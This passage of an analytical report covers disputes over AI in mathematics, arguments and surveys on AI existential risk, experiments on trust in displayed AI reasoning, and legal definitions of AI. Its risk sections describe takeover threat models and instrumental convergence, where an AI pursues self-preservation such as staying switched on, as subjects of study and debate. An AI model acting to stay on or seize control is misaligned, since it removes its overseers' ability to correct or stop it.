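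The medallists objected to AI companies using open problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. A person who solved a famous problem usually had to find a new method first. Others then discussed and simplified the method until, perhaps decades later, students could learn it from a textbook. A company that rushes out a solution may leave no time to identify the new idea or credit earlier work. The medallists also feared for students, who develop their abilities by working on problems.

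They called this part of a wider misalignment that also affects other sciences and creative work, and wanted society to deal with it urgently (정, 2026, *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, in Korean). Their complaints also imply narrower remedies. Companies would have to stop treating open problems as a scoreboard and write up their results carefully enough for others to use.

The argument about proxies is good. Chess skill was a sign of general ability in people but not in Deep Blue, and a solved problem may be a sign of new insight only when a person has solved it. Mathematicians can check this by seeing whether AI proofs lead to new methods and better textbooks as often as human proofs did. If they do, the medallists will have been wrong about the harm. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago has already rewritten the six-sphere argument more clearly and expects others to generalise it.

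### Mathematicians who disagree

Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but refused to sign the medallists' letter. Gowers (2026) says in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematicians range from those who want understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and that neither temperament is wrong. He had set out this view a quarter of a century earlier. Both solving and understanding were therefore established goals long before AI threatened anyone's work, and the medallists gave one of them priority.

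Gowers does support their point about learning. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and took the differences between successive cubes, then the differences of those differences. He discovered that for $n$th powers this always leads to a constant, $n!$, which is 2 for squares and 6 for cubes. Prony's human computers had used the same regularity without needing to understand it. Gowers got no closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but when a teacher later explained difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had already found them himself.

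Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, did not sign either. He told Quanta Magazine in *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that he loves solving hard problems and being first to do so. Plus Magazine (2026) reports that he is temporarily leaving academic work for Google DeepMind, and that he expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions, as well as at proofs. If he is right, mathematicians will not be able to set themselves apart for long by saying that machines solve problems while people understand them.

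Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that standards for proof and understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it when the startup Axiom Math produced a formal version in November 2026 and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Nguyen's employer gains if people accept proofs they cannot follow, but the example is still a problem for anyone who holds only machines to Thurston's standard.

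Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that mathematics is about understanding but complained that its institutions have never behaved that way. Departments count papers, and journals compete for results. He argued that mathematicians, having rewarded output for decades, can hardly object when machines are good at producing it. This is the most damaging reply, because although the medallists' criterion predates 2026, their profession had until then been content to hire and promote people by output. A department that took the declaration seriously would have to give more credit to people who explain proofs, whether a human or a machine found them.

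### Who counts as an author

Credit was already in dispute. Alper, Barany and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) in June after a conference at Leiden University. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that mathematicians should not give them to automated systems. More than 4,400 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. But OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). By then about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) had put the figure at 4 per cent in April.

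Most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper, according to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, gives the same reason and also rejects calling such systems "scientists". Like the case for human judges, this argument would hold even if the systems reasoned perfectly. It is stronger against Anthropic's practice than against OpenAI's, because a company can correct a mistake and answer for plagiarism, though readers cannot tell from its name which person can explain the proof.

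Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, calls its rule of human authorship a political statement, not something that follows from the concept of an author. He made this point in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, responding to mathematicians who had declined to sign the declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI system with a valid proof.

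All three of Gieryn's occasions for boundary-work appear here. The Leiden group explicitly aims to protect the autonomy of mathematics. It asks for public laboratories independent of industry, and for companies to get consent before training models on mathematicians' papers. The rule on authorship excludes a rival. The companies are expanding into a field that mathematicians controlled.

The companies, too, describe their systems in whatever way suits the occasion. When OpenAI announces that agents found a proof, the agents' autonomy helps to advertise the product. On credit, Bubeck says the unit distance proof was an achievement of the whole company, and that nobody should single out the few people who prompted the model and checked its work. Both descriptions may be true. Anthropic and OpenAI also co-fund a $15 million Simons Foundation programme that supports workshops on standards for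 evaluating AI in mathematics, and they supply the tools those standards would cover, as Torres (2026) notes in *No. 031*.

Judged by the same questions as the mathematicians, the companies do well on timing, because their criterion was set before AI met it. In 1958 Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, and AI has now done so, 58 years after their deadline. The companies' broader claim, that success in mathematics shows an ability to reason in general, needs more support. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* points out that developers like mathematics because a program can check formal proofs, which gives them almost unlimited feedback for training. Few other kinds of work have this advantage. A company could support the broader claim by showing that training on proofs makes a model better at problems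 whose answers no program can check.

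## Beliefs about machine reasoning and estimates of risk, 2014–2026

People who expect AI's success in mathematics to carry over to other work have both more to hope for and more to fear from it. One might expect people who deny that machines reason to fear them less. Kempt and Lavie did, warning that anyone who thinks of a language model as a parrot will underestimate its risks.

The largest of these risks is existential risk, the chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Researchers call a person's estimate of it their "p(doom)". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

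*Why They Disagree* (2025) traces the dispute between these two men to their forecasts of how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. The two sides in a debate about chatbots and loneliness instead disagreed about what human connection is and whether an artificial version counts. Definitions therefore seem to matter less in arguments about extinction, although a forecast may depend on whether the forecaster thinks machines reason.

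### From "it does not reason" to "it is not dangerous"

Simon Coghlan, an ethicist at the University of Melbourne, made such a forecast in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Coghlan told The Conversation that generative AI makes pattern-based predictions about what text will satisfy a user, that its "intelligence" is seriously limited, and that there is little evidence that a devastating superintelligence is coming soon. A fuller version of this argument would go:

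1. Language models predict text and do not reason.
2. A system that does not reason cannot form goals or plan how to reach them.
3. A system without goals will not try to take power from people.
4. AI is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Whether a claim about a system's reasoning implies anything about its goals depends on how reasoning is defined. Deep Blue did not understand chess, but it reliably chose moves that led to a win, and it beat Kasparov. A system pursues a goal in this sense if it keeps selecting actions that bring about a particular result. Even if models do not reason because they lack understanding, they may still be able to pursue goals in this way. Similarly, instructions for making a nerve agent would be as dangerous from Searle's Chinese room as from a chemist.

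A better version of the argument appeals to models' failures at long tasks. A model that fails after a hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi would presumably also fail partway through a long plan to seize power. This is a good reason to think a particular model is safe, but it stops applying once a model can finish long tasks. It also depends on what the system can do, so it would be just as good if everyone agreed to call the system's behaviour reasoning.

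A system without goals of its own could still cause a catastrophe, because a person can supply the goal. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs only a system that will carry out the steps. Accidents can happen without a hostile goal. In 2023 Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warned in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI in a nuclear strike system could kill millions, and that a flawed, less intelligent system was more likely to do so than a superintelligent one.

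Richards and colleagues thought that extinction by a rogue AI was extremely unlikely, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and because people would have many chances to intervene before machines could run a whole economy. Their argument did not rely on denying that machines think, and they allowed that current models arguably have some understanding of the world.

Richards and colleagues also objected to the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of this idea, in which humans dominate other animals through superior abilities and a more able AI would dominate humans. Richards and colleagues argued that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This is a good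 example, but it also shows that something can be deadly without reasoning.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) assessed three arguments made by critics: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human weakness, and that people will have several chances to intervene. They found none of these compelling and said that the claim about distraction lacked empirical support. All three arguments are compatible with believing that machines reason well.

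### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Even a successful argument for a low probability may leave a great deal to worry about. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states a rule that engineers already follow, which is that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A common way to apply the rule is to multiply the probability of a disaster, $p$, by the loss it would cause, $L$:

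$$\text{expected loss} = p \times L$$

If $L$ is the death of eight billion people, a probability of 10 per cent gives an expected loss of 800 million lives. If learning that models do not reason lowered someone's estimate a hundredfold, to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would still be eight million lives.

Richards and colleagues compare this kind of calculation to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If $L$ is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern. This objection is fair if extinction is treated as an infinite loss, but eight billion deaths is a finite loss. Their better objection is that governments have limited money and attention and spend little on asteroids, which could also destroy humanity. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and nobody has a comparable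 record for AI.

### Worries that come from denying reasoning

People who deny that machines reason often worry about different dangers than people who believe they do. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who works with AI's glitches, considers the technology "hopelessly stupid". Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that the greatest risk is misplaced faith in "extremely brittle systems". A brittle system does well on familiar cases but fails on slightly different ones, as the models did when they subtracted the five small kiwis. An official who believes that such a system thinks a case through may not check for these mistakes.

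*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists overestimating what AI can understand and know among the risks of describing it in human terms. On this view, calling a model a reasoner is itself risky, especially if the model does not reason.

Answers to a University College London (UCL) survey of AI researchers show how differently people can react to the same belief. Asked what worried them most about AI, one researcher wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Another answered that "AI does not think and has no ethics or morals." A third worried that the public fails to recognise that AI is not intelligent and consists of statistical methods. Karanam gives these answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as examples of three of the roughly fifty categories the UCL team used to sort the replies.

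### Surveys of AI researchers

Field, who reported the estimates of Yampolskiy and LeCun, emailed about 1,090 people working on or studying AI and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16 per cent from people in industry and 9 per cent from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements. Some tended towards what Field called the "AI as controllable tool" view, agreeing that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others held the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. They expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously.

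This supports part of the argument that AI poses little risk because it does not reason, since people who expected AI to lack goals also tended to fear it less. But Field did not ask respondents whether machines reason. The two views also overlap. 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

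Field suspects that sceptics are unworried because they do not know the safety literature. Only 21 per cent of respondents were familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

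The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field also ran a relevant experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant effect. Reading one short text is a weak substitute for knowing a literature, but the experiment does not support the idea that unfamiliarity causes scepticism.

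The UCL survey was much larger. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question about their biggest worry, 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or jobs (7 per cent).

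O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology. The answers do not quite show that, because someone can name cybercrime, which is happening now, and still give extinction a 10 per cent chance. In 2023 the group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities instead. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of them gave AI more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

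The UCL survey also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining it, and 51 per cent agreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or control as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent), and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). Even so, few people in either group named existential risk or control. The survey cannot show whether expecting AGI makes people fear extinction or whether people pick up both beliefs from those around them.

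Each survey team has criticised the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as prophets, and point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the responses they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the people they emailed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suggests that people keen to make their voices heard were more likely to answer AI Impacts. The same bias could have affected any of the three surveys, because so few people responded.

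These results are also old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL team collected its answers before reasoning models appeared. Neither Field nor the UCL team reports asking whether current models reason, so their results can't show that people who deny that models reason fear AI less.

### Experiments on wording and visible thinking

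Experiments can separate cause from correlation because the experimenters decide who sees what. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two descriptions of each product. One used words that suggest a mind, a body or a speaker, such as "know" or "neurons", and the other avoided them. For each pair, the 954 participants saw one product described each way and chose which they would trust.

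Participants in the study by Inie and colleagues chose the product with the human-like description 51 per cent of the time when thinking of their own use, which was not significantly different from half. Words about knowing and deciding seemed to help in the first round, when they described recommendation systems and personal assistants. The advantage disappeared in the second round, when they described tutors and shopping aids. Participants may have cared mostly about what the products did, and some said they would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Emily Bender, one of the experimenters, had long warned about describing AI in human-like terms, so the team's hopes are unlikely to explain the lack of an overall effect.

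Showing people a machine's "thinking" has had clearer effects. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Some of them first saw a panel that displayed the chatbot's supposed thoughts for five seconds. These described either its wish to be supportive or its reliance on expert knowledge. The prompt for the advice was the same for everyone.

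People who saw the thoughts about expertise gave the chatbot an average of 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 among people who saw no thoughts, but they did not rate it as significantly more competent. One participant said it "took some time to think through my problem", although the five-second display was part of the experiment and the thoughts were only statements of good intentions.

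Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They paid 752 participants to predict which job candidates an employer would hire. Participants saw each candidate's education and experience, made a choice, saw an AI system's recommendation and then chose again. In the second half, they also saw a rating of the candidate's personality, which mattered more than either education or experience. The experimenters told them the AI did not have this rating.

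In this second half, participants agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time when they saw only the words "AI is thinking" and 81.7 per cent of the time when they saw a long version of its reasoning. A short version had almost the same effect. Knowing the candidate's personality improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning but by only 15 points for those who saw the long version. Visible reasoning therefore led some people to neglect information the AI lacked. In the first half, when people and the AI had the same facts, trusting it more had made people slightly more accurate.

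These results support Salvaggio's worry about misplaced trust better than they support any claim about fear of extinction, which none of the experiments measured. Earlier studies of perceived danger had mixed results. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), Kim and McGill found that seeing human qualities in a thing made it seem riskier to some people and less risky to others.

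### Who may speak about risk

In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) followed such warnings through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The warnings came from eminent scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs, whom Galanos called "expanding experts" because they applied their authority in one field to another. Their knowledge of AI was questionable, and AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommended that policymakers consult people who worked on AI.

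Lloyd Morgan had made a similar complaint about Garner's lack of training in psychology. The complaint was reasonable in both cases, but it stops being persuasive once people with the right training make the same claim. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

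In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies, in a public post, of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that the post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems under control, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

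Hubinger and Coxon meet the standard that Galanos set, but critics can still say that knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at predicting wars, markets or elections. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar case in *AI going rogue?*. In September 2024 they searched two academic journal databases for work on AI and existential risk, and narrowed 233 results down to 81 papers. They found that computer scientists and engineers had written most of these papers, and that almost none considered the money, chips, electricity and politics that AI depends on.

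Bareis and colleagues also found that many of the papers described AI in human terms. One said the dangerous period would begin when machines become self-conscious and can "reason according to their own views of the world". Another predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. These papers are wrong to infer danger from a humanlike mind, just as sceptics are wrong to infer safety from the lack of one, because neither inference establishes what the machine would be able to do.

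The review is less fair to papers that avoid this mistake. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for example, describes a dangerous system as one that beats humans at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues group this with an engineer's view of intelligence in which humans and machines compete. But people can test a system's hacking ability whatever they think about minds. Bareis and colleagues also left out books, blogs and other work without peer review, though they note that it dominates the debate. Their evidence shows that much of the academic literature is badly argued, but not that the danger is small.

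### Fast capability and slow institutions

People can expect rapid progress in AI without expecting catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treated AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues took the word "normal" from them. In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accepted that AI's abilities are growing fast, but expected institutions to determine how quickly it has effects. A hospital, for instance, has to retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can use even an excellent diagnostic system.

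One can hold this view and still accept that machines reason. Its main difficulty is that slow institutions delay useful applications more than harmful ones. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital to retrain its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their 2025 essay, which recommends making society more resilient. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage a system could do before anyone responded, which is close to what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

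### What each side gains

Some people called Hubinger's warning fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public and saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Safety researchers also gain funding and influence when others share their fears. A safety fellowship paid for Field's survey, which concluded that AI experts need clearer instruction in safety concepts. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help sell shares, and Coxon made the accusation while giving up a job there.

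The sceptics have interests too. Bareis and colleagues work in technology assessment and related social sciences, and they recommend more attention to the social and political questions those fields study. O'Donovan and colleagues study science and its relations with the public, and they conclude that researchers and the public need more dialogue. One of Richards's co-authors in opposing nuclear-style controls on AI research was a vice president at Google. An AI company can gain from describing its product to investors as a powerful mind and to regulators as a controllable tool, much as Tyndall described science in two ways.

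The surveys give only mixed support to the idea that people's beliefs follow their financial interests. In Field's sample, people in industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and safety researchers the least, but the sample included only about 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers. In the much larger UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, even though their employers had the most to gain from it.

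## Reasoning and inference in law, policy and contracts, 2019–2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers a program only if it "infers". Researchers can leave the meaning of a word like this open, but a company has to know whether the law applies to its software, and a court may eventually have to decide.

### How "infers" entered the law

Most of the Act's definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which adopted AI principles in May 2019. Those principles defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The definition described a system by its outputs and set no condition on how it produced them.

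In 2023 the OECD's member countries changed their definition of an AI system to say that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Almost any process can satisfy this wording, although it looks like a move towards defining AI by process. The OECD explained that a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input through a model. Its example was a neural network that classifies a photograph by addition, multiplication and a few other operations.

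The explanation cites "scientific consensus" on only one point, that a system's objectives may be implicit. For example, a self-driving car may follow traffic rules without "knowing" that they protect lives. Nothing in the explanation suggests that disputes about reasoning affected the new wording. The member countries wanted the wording to cover programs that generate text and images, and to be consistent with the rules that the EU and Japan were preparing.

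European lawmakers adopted nearly the same definition. In a recital, a passage that guides how courts read a law, they added that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Because of the "or", a system that learns from data does not also have to reason.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved draft guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) cites an international technical standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". The standard also accepts raw data as a premise, so a network whose only input is pixels can count as performing inference. Højer had proposed replacing "reasoning" with "inference" to avoid confusion, but this standard uses "reasoning"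 to define inference.

### A sales forecast under the guidelines

Suppose an ice-cream seller sold 40 ices on a day when the temperature was 10 degrees, 70 at 20 degrees and 100 at 30 degrees. Linear regression draws the straight line that best fits such records. It chooses $a$ and $b$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the temperature on day $i$ and $y_i$ is the number of ices sold. The best line has $a = 10$ and $b = 3$, so the forecast for a 25-degree day is 85 ices. The Commission divides the Act's definition into seven parts, and the program seems to meet them all.

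| Part of the definition | The ice-cream forecast |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on a computer |
| Some autonomy | It produces a number that nobody typed in |
| Possible adaptiveness | The Act does not require this |
| Objectives | It minimises the squared errors |
| Inference | It derives $a$ and $b$ from past sales |
| Outputs such as predictions | It predicts sales of 85 |
| Influence on its surroundings | The seller orders stock to match |

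The European Commission nevertheless mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" in a passage about software outside the definition. It grants that these models can infer, but holds that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Elsewhere it describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, although regression learns $a$ and $b$ from data. It is also unclear whether the passage excludes regression itself or only programs that make regression faster.

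Another exclusion, for simple prediction, covers a shop's forecast of how many items it will sell each day. The Commission seems to have in mind programs that just predict the average of past sales, so the exclusion may not cover the ice-cream seller's regression, which also takes account of the weather. The regression probably still falls outside the Act, but the seller could not be certain, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

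Whether regression counts as AI matters little in the ice cream example, because the Act places no duties on most AI systems. It matters much more for a bank that uses logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, to decide who gets a loan. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If regression is not AI, a bank could avoid the duties for high-risk uses by choosing this older method, but an applicant it wrongly refused would be no better off.

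Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) predicted that the exclusion of regression would be welcome, but found no obvious logic behind the examples. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also complained of a lack of clarity (*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, 2025). The Commission's examples are inconsistent. It lists sorting and searching among the operations by which a program can "reason" from knowledge that experts have encoded, then gives sorting a customer database as an example of software that does not reason. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems".

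More strangely, the Commission excludes chess programs that use minimax search and a hand-made scoring rule, which it classes as "classical heuristics". Deep Blue would therefore probably not count as AI. IBM also told the public in 1997 that it was not AI. The Commission also suggests that a method's long and settled use may indicate that it is only basic data processing, which comes close to writing the AI effect into regulation. A method's age has no bearing on whether it infers, though there is a practical case for excluding old methods, since regulators understand them better and may have less need to control them.

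The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act listed the techniques that would count as AI. These included statistical approaches and search methods, so the proposal would have covered both the regression and the chess program. Lawmakers later narrowed the definition to avoid regulating ordinary software, not because anyone had discovered that regression does not infer.

### Computing power and measured abilities

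For the most powerful models, the AI Act relies on a number instead of a mental term. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate the total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable weights in the model and $D$ the number of tokens in its training text. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts it. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations and falls below the line. If the developer doubles the text, the model passes it. California set its own threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, in a 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced ones.

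A company can calculate this figure before training starts, and Bubeck and Kambhampati would get the same answer. Research influenced these rules, because models trained with more computing had generally proved more capable. But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to capability. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing, and a training threshold ignores the computing a model uses when it answers, which had raised o3's score on Chollet's puzzles. The EU allows for this to some extent, since the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company above it can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities.

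Legislators can also regulate what a model can do. Under a US order of June 2026, described in heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test measures anything important. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December that would have a new regulator run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

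Comparing AI with people brings mental terms back into legal definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that can match or exceed "human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. This definition is based on outcomes, so a developer could not escape it by arguing that the model only retrieves. But the bill's summary does not specify which humans or how many tasks, even though a person who broke the ban could spend 20 years in prison. The alternative test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger that Sanders and Casar want to prevent, but it would be hard to conduct safely.

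### Conception and human authorship

US patent law gives an invention to whoever conceived it. Courts define conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. This test resembles the understanding definition of reasoning but demands less. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a federal appeals court considered who had invented the use of the drug AZT against HIV. Scientists at the drug company had the idea, and government scientists ran the tests that showed it worked on the virus in human cells. The court held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the disputed inventions before they saw the results. An inventor needs a specific solution, not just a general goal, but does not have to know that it will work, let alone why.

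In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the same appeals court ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the Patent Act, even though a machine that proposed a specific new molecule might seem to meet that standard. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The court ruled against him because the Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The judges wrote that they did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters". They also did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, but said that nothing in the record showed that one could.

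The Patent Office then had to decide how to treat inventions that people make with AI. Its February 2024 guidance required a significant human contribution, judged by a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that the test does not apply between a person and a machine because a machine cannot be a co-inventor. It now compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and asks only whether a human conceived the invention.

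Calling the model an instrument means nobody has to examine what it did, but someone still has to work out what the human did. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, makes the one the model suggests, and finds that it works. The chemist began with only a goal and had no definite idea of the molecule until reading the model's answer. A colleague who supplied the structure would be an inventor, but when a model supplies it, there may be no inventor and therefore no valid patent. Companies thus have a reason to describe a model as a discoverer in their advertising and as equipment in their patent applications.

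Thaler brought a similar case over a picture that he said another of his systems had made by itself. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court relied mostly on other parts of the statute, which make a copyright last for the author's lifetime plus 70 years and let it pass to a widow or children. The judges also remarked that machines lack minds and do not intend anything, but they cited no research on the question, and their decision did not depend on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026.

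The ruling still allows people who use AI as a tool to claim authorship. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to be its author, although someone who arranges or alters the output may own that contribution. Authorship therefore depends on what the person did, as inventorship does in patent law. The mathematicians' rule against AI authors is based more on who can answer for mistakes.

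### Laws about personhood and sentience

Some American legislators want to settle the legal status of machines in advance. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to recognise artificial intelligence, land, bodies of water, plants, animals or the weather as legal persons. Campaigners elsewhere had already won legal rights for rivers. Because the ban covers water and plants as well as AI, it clearly does not rest on a theory of how machines think.

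Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025 by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, goes further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law, bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and make their owners and users responsible for the harm they cause. Claggett wanted to keep people in control of such decisions and accountable for them.

The declaration adds little to these rules. Companies can own property and be held liable for damage although nobody thinks they have feelings, so legal personhood does not usually require sentience. A state could also make owners liable for what a sentient machine does, as it can for a dog that bites. The bill defines AI by its ability to simulate human cognitive functions such as learning and problem solving. "Simulate" suggests that the machine does not really learn or solve problems, but the bill gives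 no criterion for telling the difference. It would not need one, because it treats all such systems alike.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI and gained rights to use its technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI, then controlled by a non-profit, presented the exclusion as a way to keep the most powerful technology out of commercial hands.

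The side that would gain from a declaration of AGI therefore had the power to make one. The definition also gave the board wide discretion, since it did not specify how to count the kinds of work or whether a system that needed some supervision was "highly autonomous". The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, which required OpenAI to develop systems capable of earning the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion.

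The $100 billion profit threshold made some sense as a contract term. Accountants can estimate profits, and the figure protected Microsoft from losing its rights before it had earned a return. The two companies could also use it without accepting Searle's or Chollet's views. It is still an absurd criterion of intelligence, because a popular telephone can earn that much.

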